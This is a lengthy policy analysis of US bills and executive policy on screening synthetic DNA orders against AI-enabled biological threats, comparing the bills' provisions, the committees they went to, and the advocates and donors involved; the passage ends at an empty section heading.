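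Lawmakers who worry about AI are interested in DNA suppliers because a design on a computer can't infect anyone until someone makes the molecule. Many laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies. In the Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), Brian Babin, the chairman of the House Science Committee, said that an American company or university can buy made-to-order DNA and receive it within days.

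Screening at the synthesis stage works the same way whichever AI model produced the design. It still applies if the user downloaded a model and removed its safeguards, or copied a published sequence without using AI.

### How screening works

Suppliers check both the order and the customer. They use software to compare the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, whose entries specialists call "sequences of concern". They also find out who is buying and whether the buyer has a legitimate use for the product. Jason Gammack, chief executive of the DNA supplier Ansa Biotechnologies, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if the software flags an order, staff look into the customer, the institution and the purpose before deciding whether to make it.

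A match doesn't show bad intent, because a vaccine researcher may need part of a dangerous virus. The decision whether to fill the order therefore often depends on what the supplier learns about the customer.

Some laboratories make their own DNA with benchtop synthesizers, so no supplier sees the sequences. The synthesizer's manufacturer has to vet the buyer instead and build screening into the machine.

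*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history of screening in 2002, when researchers made poliovirus chemically. Private groups wrote screening software for suppliers in the mid-2000s, and in 2009 a group of suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has a common screening protocol. The health department's guidance, described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends customer checks, records of who receives sequences of concern, and similar precautions for benchtop machines. Suppliers are free to ignore the guidance, and Gammack called the arrangement "largely an honor system".

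In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) strengthened the advice with its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, under which research agencies were to require their grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed a set of best practices. Suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance, however. A year later, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

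### The Securing Gene Synthesis Act

Markey and Eshoo wanted to write screening into the law behind the Federal Select Agent Program. Markey's version, S. 2400, would have directed the health secretary to require DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines to screen for misuse. The health department would have verified that they did, and could have charged fees to pay for enforcement. Federal agencies, and anyone receiving federal funds, could have bought only from verified companies.

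The bill covered custom DNA and RNA for customers in the United States. It set the threshold for screening at the shortest sequence that a supplier could judge unambiguously, rather than at a fixed length. This would have let the department adjust the figure as tools improved. The secretary could also have exempted whole classes of supplier after weighing the costs and benefits.

The penalties were less carefully drafted. A violator could have lost federal research funding, but the bill attaches that penalty to the paragraph on fees, apparently by mistake, instead of to the purchasing rule that follows it. The penalty would not have affected private suppliers that had no such funding. The Select Agent Program's existing fines would probably have applied to them, because the new rules would have been part of the same regulations. The bill set no deadline for writing the new rules.

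S. 2400 went to the Senate HELP Committee. Congress's last recorded action on Eshoo's H.R. 4702 was to refer it to House Energy and Commerce's Health Subcommittee on 21 July 2023. Both versions expired in January 2025.

### The bill that passed the House

Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, introduced the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029) on 28 April 2025, and it went to the House Science Committee. Nucleic acids are the family of molecules that includes DNA and RNA.

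The *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026) would have NIST do the research needed for better screening. NIST would study how accurate and reliable screening tools are, advise on protecting databases of dangerous sequences, and work out how to check that a supplier's system works. It would also bring together companies, universities, nonprofits and customers to agree on best practices, and report the group's findings to Congress within 18 months of its first meeting. The bill authorizes $5 million a year through fiscal year 2031, out of money already authorized for NIST.

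No supplier would have to follow the resulting standards. Babin told the House that NIST "does not regulate industry", and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, which he chairs, presented the lack of new mandates as a benefit in *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*.

The House took up H.R. 3029 on 20 July 2026 under suspension of the rules. Only Babin and Salinas spoke, both in favor, and the House passed the bill without a recorded vote. The Senate received it the next day and referred it to the Commerce Committee, the latest action that BillTrack50 lists. The easy passage suggests that few members object to better standards, but it is weak evidence about support for a mandate, because the House didn't vote on one.

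### The Cotton–Klobuchar bill

Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, on 29 January 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department one year to write binding rules. The rules would apply to companies that make and sell synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and to those that sell synthesis machines there. Foreign companies with American customers would have to comply, and the rules would apply whether or not the buyer had federal funding.

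Suppliers would have to verify their customers and screen orders against a list of sequences of concern. The Commerce Department would maintain the list, with a fast procedure for adding sequences provisionally, and would have to update its rules at least every two years. Suppliers could also share information about suspicious orders through a system that protects customers' privacy, which would help them notice patterns that no single company could see.

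The department would audit suppliers and probe them at random intervals for weaknesses, as an attacker would. A supplier that failed would get time to fix the problem before losing its approved status. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation or to award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company.

The system is workable, but the bill's text needs corrections. It authorizes no money for the audits and doesn't expressly require suppliers to keep records of their orders, although auditors could hardly work without them. Anyone with federal funds would have to buy from a compliant supplier, but the bill sets no penalty for buyers who don't, because the attorney general could sue only over the screening and customer rules. The enforcement section also refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that doesn't exist.

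The bill describes screening as a "stopgap" while the government develops a wider strategy. OSTP would have 90 days to assess how agencies oversee biosafety and biosecurity and to write a plan for improving that oversight. It would also advise Congress on whether to create a new body, a cautious first step toward the single oversight body that the biotechnology commission recommended. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) wrote in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* that the commission's proposal partly inspired the bill. The commission and the suppliers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies endorsed the bill, according to the Office of Senator Cotton.

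| | Securing Gene Synthesis Act | H.R. 3029 | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with new duties | Suppliers to US customers; makers of synthesis machines | None | Suppliers to US customers; sellers of synthesis machines |
| Who writes the rules | Health department | NIST, as voluntary standards | Commerce Department |
| Testing | Health department verifies suppliers | NIST studies screening tools | Audits and random tests of suppliers |
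| Penalties | Loss of research funding; probably fines | None | Court orders; damages of up to $750,000 |
| Committees | Senate HELP; House Energy and Commerce | House Science; Senate Commerce | Senate Commerce |
| Last known status | Expired in January 2025 | Passed the House on 20 July 2026; in Senate committee | Pending in November 2026 |

Of these three bills, only H.R. 3029 mentions artificial intelligence. S. 3741 includes a related finding that people are increasingly able to design new sequences.

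### H.R. 10197

August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced a House bill on 31 August 2026 to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce" (Congressional Record, 2026). That wording suggests that the sponsors had the whole market in mind, not only buyers with federal grants. Unlike the title of S. 3741, which names the commerce secretary, the House bill's official title names no agency. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* called the House bill narrower than the Senate one.

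The House sent H.R. 10197 to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) still listed it there a day later. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) treated both bills as pending on 12 November. In NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan wrote that each bill had strengths and asked the sponsors to combine them. They aimed for a law early in the 120th Congress, when both bills will have expired.

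### The June 2026 open letter

Supporters had hoped for quicker action. The open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* appeared late on 3 June 2026, according to the trade publication GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said it was one of the organizers. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the heads of several DNA suppliers, and researchers who disagree about how dangerous AI is.

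They asked legislators to require DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines to check requests for sequences of concern and confirm that customers were legitimate. They also wanted suppliers to record their orders, so that investigators could trace a threat that the first check had missed. Knowing that orders can be traced might also deter some people from misusing them.

The signatories called the evidence on AI's present danger "genuinely mixed". They argued that people can support screening whatever their view of AI, since scientists had recognized the weakness decades earlier. This is a good way to make the case, because the February 2026 trial left it unclear how much chatbots help novices in a laboratory, and checking DNA orders would be useful regardless.

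*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* called on Congress to act "this session". It also encouraged states to consider requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines, to avoid a patchwork of conflicting laws. Gammack gave California credit for its screening bill, AB 1864, but thought that customers could easily get around a mixture of state rules. S. 3741 would replace voluntary federal guidance, but it would not fully resolve the differences between state rules because it has no provision overriding state law.

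### The executive order and the November 2026 policy

The White House acted before Congress. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research", which covered both dangerous pathogen research and synthetic DNA. The order required agencies to revise or replace the 2024 screening framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The administration's AI Action Plan also described screening as a critical safeguard, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. But the replacement framework was 15 months late.

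OSTP's successor framework, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on 5 November 2026 and applies to recipients of federal life sciences funding. Once the policy is fully in force, in October 2027, a university laboratory with such funding must buy any gene it orders from a certified company, which the policy calls an "Adherent Supplier". The supplier must screen orders of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA) with software that NIST has verified. It must also verify the customer and keep its records for at least eight years.

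Under the new policy, operators of the screening software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve. The government had already asked suppliers to report suspicious orders under the 2024 framework, but the reports from software operators are new. NIST will set standard deadlines and procedures for reporting.

If the laboratory buys elsewhere, it could lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. A single researcher's violation can count against the whole university. The policy also makes compliance relevant to federal payments under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, so falsely claiming to comply could lead to a fraud case.

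NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test both screening software and suppliers for weaknesses. These tests are the biggest improvement on the 2024 framework, because suppliers can no longer qualify simply by stating that they comply. But NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, welcomed the move to verified screening but doubted that NIST would have the money or time it needed, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*. The $5 million a year in H.R. 3029 would pay for closely related research, though Congress would still have to appropriate it.

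The policy is also stricter about benchtop machines. A new synthesizer must block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. This requirement doesn't cover the many machines that laboratories already own. The government encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back the old machines.

The larger limit is that the policy applies only to buyers who receive federal money. A start-up with private investors could still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. The policy's drafters wanted agencies to encourage screening of all orders, but NTI found nothing in the text to enforce that aim. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hoped that suppliers would respond by screening everyone. Some probably will, since it is easier than running separate systems for two kinds of customer, but a company that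 sells only to privately funded customers has much less reason to screen.

### Whether Congress should require screening

A statute could cover those private customers. The November policy mainly affects buyers at institutions that have biosafety staff and could lose federal grants, but someone planning an attack doesn't need a federal grant. A law would also be harder to undo. The 2024 framework lasted about a year before a new president ordered its replacement, and a later administration could replace the current policy too.

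The cost of screening is a real objection to a mandate, but companies that screen voluntarily already pay it. Gammack wrote that screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, while a supplier that skips it may win the order. A mandate would make competitors accept the same costs and delays. His company would benefit, but that doesn't make him wrong about the incentive to skip screening.

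Mandatory screening would also take up researchers' time and might raise the prices they pay. Esvelt expected the November policy to create a great deal of work for institutions' biosafety officers. The sponsors of S. 3741 tried to limit the burden by allowing faster review for established institutions and by exempting plainly harmless products from customer checks. Both ideas seem sensible, as long as faster review still includes checking the sequence, because a respected university can employ someone who intends harm.

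Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed to the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over the rules meant to control it. The risk is plausible because suppliers and Aclid, which sells screening software, have endorsed S. 3741, and the Commerce Department would consult industry experts when drawing up its list. Large companies might press for rules that they already meet and that smaller rivals would struggle to afford.

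In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) recommended expanding the business of outside screening companies. That would help small suppliers, which could pay for a service instead of building their own, but it would also create another industry with a stake in the rules. Independent testing offers better protection because random tests would show whether suppliers catch dangerous orders, whatever influence they had over the standards. S. 3741 would require the annual report to Congress to include the number of suppliers that had passed verification, and Congress should also ask for the number that failed the tests.

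Foreign suppliers are harder to regulate. ChinaTalk estimated that China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers, and warned that customers could send their orders to countries with looser rules. The figure counts companies and doesn't measure how much DNA they sell. S. 3741 would apply to any foreign supplier with American customers, but a company with no property in the United States could probably ignore an American court. The bill doesn't expressly cover exports. NTI wanted a law that covers sales to both foreign and domestic customers.

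Hopkins argued that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep their access to the American market, even without a treaty. That is likely for large exporters but less likely for companies that sell only in their own countries. An American law would still have more effect on foreign DNA suppliers than on foreign AI models, because anyone can download a model in seconds, but DNA has to be shipped to its buyer. ChinaTalk suggested that the United States and China discuss common screening rules in their AI talks, since screening places little burden on AI developers and is relatively easy to verify.

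AI may also help people design dangerous sequences that current screening tools do not recognize. Customer checks and order records would still help in those cases. Under S. 3741, NIST would also develop guidelines for judging unfamiliar sequences.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who supports screening, cautioned that people can modify DNA without having it made from scratch. She called screening one tool among many and wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. That is a good reason for Congress not to treat a screening law as a substitute for the overdue pandemic preparedness renewal. Screening and preparedness need not compete for much money, because suppliers and their customers would pay for most of the screening.

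Congress could write a better law now than it could have in 2023, because NIST has to build the verification system anyway. As drafted, S. 3741 might require grant recipients to satisfy both the Commerce Department's rules and the White House's, because it would replace only voluntary federal guidance and the November policy is mandatory for them. A combined bill could avoid this by making NIST's verification the standard for every supplier. It could also fund NIST's work and add the recordkeeping that the June signatories requested.

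## Committees, sponsors and advocates compared

Markey's 2023 bill on screening DNA orders would have given the job to the health secretary. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill of 2026 would give it to the commerce secretary, and that bill went to a different Senate committee. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) endorsed bills on AI or biosecurity in both years, so the change of committee doesn't necessarily mean that different groups care about the problem.

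### Which bills count

The count covers twelve bills, six from each of the last two Congresses. A bill qualifies if it would have the government study, test for or reduce the biological dangers of AI, or if it concerns DNA synthesis screening. Screening bills qualify even if they never mention AI, because screening could stop someone from turning a dangerous design into a molecule. House and Senate companions count as one bill, and a bill reintroduced in a new Congress counts again.

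The table also lists some measures outside the count, namely provisions of the defense authorization law (NDAA) and bills meant mainly to strengthen or protect American biotechnology. S. 4069 represents the biotechnology commission's other data and laboratory bills. The table omits the FRONTIER Act and Lieu's shutdown bill because they deal with advanced AI in general. It also omits drafts that were never introduced and biodefense bills with no known provision on AI, such as the 2026 pandemic preparedness renewal.

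| Congress | Measure | Sponsors and relevant committee seats | Committee of referral | Agency tasked | Documented supporters | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118th | AI risk assessment (S. 2399, H.R. 4704) | Markey, Budd (HELP, Commerce); Eshoo, Crenshaw (House Energy and Commerce) | Senate HELP; House Energy and Commerce | ASPR | Johns Hopkins center, NTI, Federation of American Scientists, Institute for Progress | Referred |
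| 118th | AI threat strategy (S. 2346) | Budd, Markey (HELP, Commerce) | Senate HELP | Health department | Announced jointly with S. 2399 | Referred |
| 118th | AI study in preparedness renewal (S. 2333, section 407) | Drafted within HELP | Senate HELP | Health department, through the National Academies | — | Approved in committee |
| 118th | DNA screening mandate (S. 2400, H.R. 4702) | Markey (HELP, Commerce); Eshoo (House Energy and Commerce) | Senate HELP; House Energy and Commerce | Health department | — | Referred |
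| 118th | Voluntary AI testing (S. 4178) | Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn (Commerce) | Senate Commerce | NIST | — | Approved in committee |
| 118th | Mandatory AI testing (S. 5616) | Romney, Hassan (HELP, Homeland Security); Reed, King (Armed Services); Moran (Commerce) | Senate Commerce | New Commerce Department office | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Center for AI Policy | Referred |
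| 119th | AI threat strategy (S. 501) | Budd (Commerce); Markey (HELP, Commerce) | Senate HELP | Health department | — | Referred |
| 119th | DNA screening standards (H.R. 3029) | Salinas, McCormick (House Science) | House Science; Senate Commerce | NIST | — | Passed the House |
| 119th | Mandatory AI testing (S. 2938) | Hawley, Blumenthal (Judiciary); Blackburn (Commerce) | Senate Commerce | Energy Department | — | Referred |
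| 119th | DNA screening mandate (S. 3741) | Cotton (Intelligence); Klobuchar (Commerce) | Senate Commerce | Commerce Department | Biotechnology commission, Johns Hopkins center, NTI, Engineering Biology Research Consortium, four companies | Referred |
| 119th | Voluntary AI testing (S. 3952) | Young, Cantwell, Hickenlooper, Blackburn (Commerce) | Senate Commerce | NIST | — | Referred |
| 119th | DNA screening (H.R. 10197) | Pfluger (House Energy and Commerce); Houlahan (Armed Services) | House Energy and Commerce | None named in the title | NTI, if combined with S. 3741 | Referred |
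| 119th, not counted | White House biotechnology office (S. 1387, H.R. 2756) | Young (Commerce) | Senate HELP held a hearing | White House | Biotechnology commission | Hearing |
| 119th, not counted | AI-ready data (S. 4069, H.R. 7907) | Young, Luján (Commerce) | Senate Commerce; House Science | NIST | Biotechnology commission | Referred |
| 119th, not counted | Two critical infrastructure bills (H.R. 10568, H.R. 10569 and companions) | Young (Commerce); Hassan (Homeland Security); Bice, Khanna, Peters | Probably the homeland security committees | Department of Homeland Security | Biotechnology commission | Introduced |
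| 119th, NDAA | AI-ready data for the military (fiscal 2026, section 245) | Added in negotiations | Armed Services | Defense Department | Biotechnology commission | Law |
| 119th, NDAA | Biosecurity framework for AI models (Senate, fiscal 2027, section 1654) | Senate Armed Services | Armed Services | Defense Department | — | Approved in committee |
| 119th, NDAA | Cloud laboratory pilot (House, fiscal 2027) | House Armed Services | Armed Services | Defense Department | Biotechnology commission | Approved in committee |

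Fewer than half of the twelve counted bills have a documented endorser. A dash is therefore weak evidence that a bill lacked support.

### The count by Congress

In the 118th Congress, four of the six counted bills went to Senate HELP and two to Senate Commerce. In the 119th, only one went to HELP, while three went to Senate Commerce, one to House Science and one to House Energy and Commerce. The bills also shifted away from health agencies, which had the main task in four of the earlier bills but only one of the later ones.

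HELP's four bills are closer to one campaign than to four separate signs of interest. They all appeared in the same week of July 2023. Markey's name is on three of them, and the fourth drew on his risk assessment bill.

Hopkins and her co-author Ishan Mehta list two more screening bills from the 118th Congress: S. 2356, from Hickenlooper and Budd, and H.R. 9194, which had the same title as the later H.R. 3029. Adding both would give HELP four or five of the eight bills, depending on which committee S. 2356 went to, and HELP's share would still fall sharply in the next Congress. In June 2026, House Science also approved Jay Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Counting it would make the move toward the technology committees larger.

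Nine of the twelve bills got no further than referral. Committees approved two others, and the House passed H.R. 3029. All three came from members of the committee that first considered them, and none would have placed duties on companies. With so few bills, it is hard to tell which of these two advantages mattered more. S. 2938 had neither, since Hawley and Blumenthal were not on the Commerce Committee and their bill would have placed duties on companies. Only one of the committee's 28 members had cosponsored it, according to LegisLetter.

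A committee's support doesn't guarantee that a bill will pass quickly. The House Science Committee approved H.R. 3029 on 29 April 2025, a day after its introduction, according to the official record on GovInfo. The House then took almost 15 months to pass it.

The Armed Services committees have three of the fifteen measures, including the only one to become law. All three are NDAA provisions, so excluding those provisions would leave these committees with no measures and Congress with none enacted. The enacted provision, section 245, concerns the quality of biological data for AI, so Congress has not enacted any measure on this list that deals directly with misuse.

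The comparison also depends on what is counted. The commission counts 26 enacted provisions, which would make the defense committees look dominant, but most of those provisions have little to do with AI. Mehta and Hopkins instead count "actions", and found three federal actions on DNA screening from 2006 to 2018 and 18 since 2022. Their list is useful evidence of growing attention, but only five of those 18 actions are bills, and the rest include letters, reports and executive orders.

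### How committees gain new subjects

*The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions* (King 1994) describes two ways a committee can gain a subject. Its chamber can add the subject to the written rules, which happens rarely. More often, a member introduces a bill that does not clearly belong to any committee, and the parliamentarian chooses one, which sets a precedent for later bills on the subject. King called authority gained the first way statutory jurisdiction and the second common law jurisdiction, because judges also build common law from earlier cases.

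When a bill is ambiguous, the parliamentarians look at what they call "the weight of the bill" and try to send the bill to the committee whose members know the most about a related subject. This gives legislators a reason to tie a new problem to something their committee already handles.

King tested the idea on the House Commerce Committee, now called Energy and Commerce. He compared the subjects of 2,534 of its hearings from 1947 to 1990 with the written rules, leaving out oversight hearings when he measured jurisdiction. More than 90 percent of the committee's activity fell within the rules just after Congress rewrote them in 1946, but by 1974 more than a third fell outside them. Over the whole period, the committee gained 133 new issues through referrals, 110 of them in connection with a bill on a subject it already controlled.

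The same committee had gained authority over public health in this way during the nineteenth century. Its work began with trade and shipping, which led to quarantine rules at seaports. Steamboat boiler explosions also killed 1,155 people on western rivers between 1848 and 1852. The government put hospitals along the busy rivers, and the service that ran them later became the Public Health Service. By the end of the century, the Commerce Committee had broad authority over health, although the written rules did not mention it until 1946.

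Legislators could attach AI and biology to existing law in several ways. Markey and Budd began with the health department's duty to watch for biological threats, while Young began with NIST's work on technical standards. Each starting point would give a different committee a claim to later bills. King's *Turf Wars* attributes such changes in jurisdiction both to legislators seeking an electoral advantage and to parliamentarians handling ambiguous bills.

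King's theory fits this record, with one complication. HELP received the 2023 screening mandate, which should have helped it claim the next one if precedent depended on subject alone. But the next Senate mandate went to Commerce.

### One duty, drafted twice

Both Senate bills would require DNA suppliers to screen for misuse, but they were sent to different committees. Markey's bill would amend public health law, and it went to the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee. Cotton and Klobuchar wrote theirs as an instruction to the commerce secretary, and it went to the Commerce Committee. The sponsors' choice of law and agency is the most likely reason for the different referrals, since the bills address much the same danger and cover much the same companies.

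In the House, Eshoo's 2023 screening bill and Pfluger and Houlahan's 2026 bill both went to Energy and Commerce, even though the 2026 bill's title refers to interstate and foreign commerce. That committee handles subjects that the Senate divides between HELP and Commerce, so House referrals alone show no move from health to commerce.

Referral is therefore weak evidence of who championed an issue and better evidence of how the sponsors chose to write the bill. Sponsors may write a bill with a particular committee in mind, but they may also copy a commission's recommendation or use whichever agency already has suitable staff. Markey and Budd sat on both HELP and Commerce in 2023, so they could have drafted their AI bills for either committee and still been members of the one that considered them.

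The commission's influence may explain much of the change in the screening bills. It wanted a new biosecurity body in the Commerce Department, and Evans and colleagues trace the Cotton–Klobuchar bill partly to that proposal. The new agency can therefore be explained without a takeover by AI specialists.

### What hearings can do

King excluded oversight hearings from his jurisdiction figures because a hearing without a bill sets no referral precedent. Such hearings can still be useful in a contest over a new subject. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner argue in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* that chairs use them to claim future jurisdiction and to push reluctant rival committees into acting.

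The December 2025 hearing at House Energy and Commerce shows that some members were interested in AI and biology, but gives little sign that the committee was seeking new jurisdiction. The committee already had a strong claim to the subject because it had received the House's 2023 bills on AI risk and DNA screening, and it did not follow the hearing with a bill of its own.

The House Science Committee has also held a hearing on biosecurity. House Science Committee Democrats' *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* gives the hearing's full title, which ends with "Securing U.S. Leadership in a Global Race". The title treats biosecurity as part of a contest over technology, a subject that suits the committee better than hospitals or vaccines.

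### How advocates choose where to go

Organizations also look for receptive officials. Pralle (2003), in *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, defined venue shopping as the search for the decision setting with the best prospects of success. She built on the 1993 argument by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones that advocates can change policy by moving an issue to a new setting. How advocates describe the issue matters, because a health problem and a technology problem attract different officials. Pralle's study of Canadian forest advocates supported the theory but gave a more complicated account of how groups choose venues.

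The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is an example of how this can work without any change of mission. *AIxBio*, the center's list of its work on AI and biology, includes five submissions to NIST or its AI Safety Institute between February 2024 and March 2025. The center also wrote to another Commerce Department agency, the Energy Department and the biotechnology commission. The list contains no submission to the health department.

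This could be venue shopping, but some of it can be explained more simply by the center responding when NIST and the other agencies asked for public comments. Agencies that already had AI projects also gave biosecurity experts more chances to contribute. The list covers only the center's AI work, so it doesn't show how often the center's staff spoke to health officials on other subjects.

Besides answering requests, NTI has recommended that Congress provide at least $8 million a year for CAISI to develop safety standards for AI and biology. It also supported the commission's idea of a new biosecurity agency, which would work with CAISI on AI. The sum for CAISI is small next to the $150 million to $300 million over five years that NTI wanted for new biosecurity and biosafety methods. NTI added AI to its older program.

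### What each group of advocates wanted

Health security centers have supported the widest range of bills. In 2023, the Johns Hopkins center endorsed an assessment by ASPR. In 2026, it welcomed a bill for screening rules from the Commerce Department, and its director, Tom Inglesby, hoped Congress would enact it promptly (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2026). NTI endorsed the same bill as a chance to build biosecurity into the growing bioeconomy. Both organizations seem to have cared more about getting safeguards than about which department ran them.

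Biotechnology companies have a more direct stake. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton listed Ginkgo Bioworks, Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Aclid among the endorsers of the screening mandate. A mandate could bring business to Ginkgo and Aclid. Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies, which supply DNA, could benefit from rules that bind their less careful competitors.

The industry was interested in regulation before the current concern about AI. In 2004, Congress made it a crime, punishable by at least 25 years in prison, to synthesize the smallpox virus without permission. The law covered any virus with at least 85 percent of smallpox's genetic sequence, which arguably included the virus used in the vaccine. DNA companies worried that they might break the law by filling an ordinary order. Seven of them formed a consortium in 2006, partly to lobby for better rules, according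 to Epstein and colleagues.

A federal biosecurity advisory board also recommended mandatory screening standards in December 2006. It wanted buyers with federal funding to use only suppliers that followed those standards. The main ideas in today's screening bills therefore predate the Cotton–Klobuchar bill by almost two decades, and AI gave supporters another reason to press for them.

AI policy groups appear mainly as supporters of bills on testing models. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy welcomed Romney's bill, but neither is on Cotton's list of endorsers for the screening mandate. Their absence from that list does not show that either group opposed screening. Their interest in biology was part of a wider concern about the dangers of advanced models, including cyberattacks.

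AI companies took part in both debates, through Anthropic's proposals on model testing and the June letter on DNA screening. Screening would require little of them, since DNA suppliers would do most of the work. Their support for it is therefore weaker evidence of their willingness to accept regulation than their positions on rules for their own models.

### Shared donors and staff

One donor, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), connects much of this field. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave the Johns Hopkins center $16 million in 2017, well before Congress took up AI and biological weapons. It has ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and often prioritizes catastrophic risks.

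Open Philanthropy later funded the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, Bordelon (2023) reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The fellows in Congress came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who worked with Schumer on AI, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Bordelon also reported a Horizon fellow in Blumenthal's office.

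Horizon's fellows usually spend one or two years in a placement. Most have backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. The article also identifies Open Philanthropy as an early backer of OpenAI. Critics therefore worried that a wealthy donor was promoting its own view of AI and that it had ties to a company Congress might regulate.

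Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, once sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. In October 2023, he told colleagues that RAND's analysis had informed an important White House action expected the following week. At the end of that month, President Biden signed his AI order, which included provisions on biological models and DNA screening. Matheny's remark is evidence that RAND influenced the executive branch, but it does not show that RAND wrote any bill in Congress.

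### Did AI safety donors shape the agenda?

Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reported that more than half a dozen skeptical researchers on AI and biosecurity complained that staff funded by these donors were skewing the debate in Congress. Bordelon suggested that attention to an AI catastrophe might crowd out other concerns and benefit leading AI companies. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight has argued that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest, the Washington Examiner reported.

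The criticism is more persuasive about what legislators pay attention to than about legislation. A fellow can decide which expert a senator meets or which danger a briefing covers first, and these choices are seldom made public. A donor that pays for staff, think tanks and advocacy groups can also make one view seem more widespread than it is, because endorsements of a bill from three organizations it funds are not three independent judgments.

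Horizon's supporters reply that Congress has too little technical expertise and that the program helps fill the gap. Outside groups have placed scientists in congressional offices for decades. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which argues for donating to Horizon, reports that every fellow who had completed the program stayed in policy or public service. This partly answers the worry that fellows are on loan from the AI industry. It also means a donor's choice of fellows can affect policy long after the fellowship ends.

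Some supporters found the coverage unfair. One complained in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA*, that it made ordinary interest in long-term risks look suspicious. A commenter nevertheless thought funders' links to AI companies deserved discussion.

The bills give the critics only limited support. Markey, Budd and Eshoo introduced the 2023 health bills, and none is among the senators whose fellows Bordelon described in that passage. This does not rule out influence, because his examples may be incomplete and a donor can also work through advocacy groups. But the screening proposal had circulated among scientists and companies since the mid-2000s, so a donor could make it more prominent without having invented it.

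Donors also do not appear to have captured Congress. They may have helped put the danger on the agenda, but Congress has not regulated it. Both mandatory testing bills, which match the concerns of AI safety groups most closely, stalled in committee. The provision that became law helps the Defense Department use biological data with AI.

### Whether biodefense and AI had separate constituencies

Among specialists in engineered pathogens, the biodefense and AI constituencies overlapped from the beginning. Eshoo wrote to the White House about AI and biosecurity in October 2022, according to the list by Mehta and Hopkins. That was a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. She had sponsored a House version of the 2019 preparedness renewal and co-chaired the congressional AI caucus.

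Young is just as hard to assign to one field, since he helped lead the Senate's AI forums and also chairs the biotechnology commission. The advocates moved between fields too. Pannu worked at Google AI before joining the Johns Hopkins center, which asked AI officials for safeguards on models and Congress for rules on DNA.

Biodefense groups, broadly defined, differed much more clearly in what they needed from Congress. Hospitals and state health officials depend on PAHPA for money and equipment, and their main requests for the 2026 renewal were about those needs. Groups that specialize in deliberate misuse were more likely to extend that work to AI policy.

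On the AI side, some groups treated biology as one of several catastrophic dangers, while the sponsors of the data bills saw it mainly as an opportunity for American science. The specialists still sometimes testified at separate hearings, as the witness lists from 2023 and 2025 show.

### Three accounts of how the issue spread

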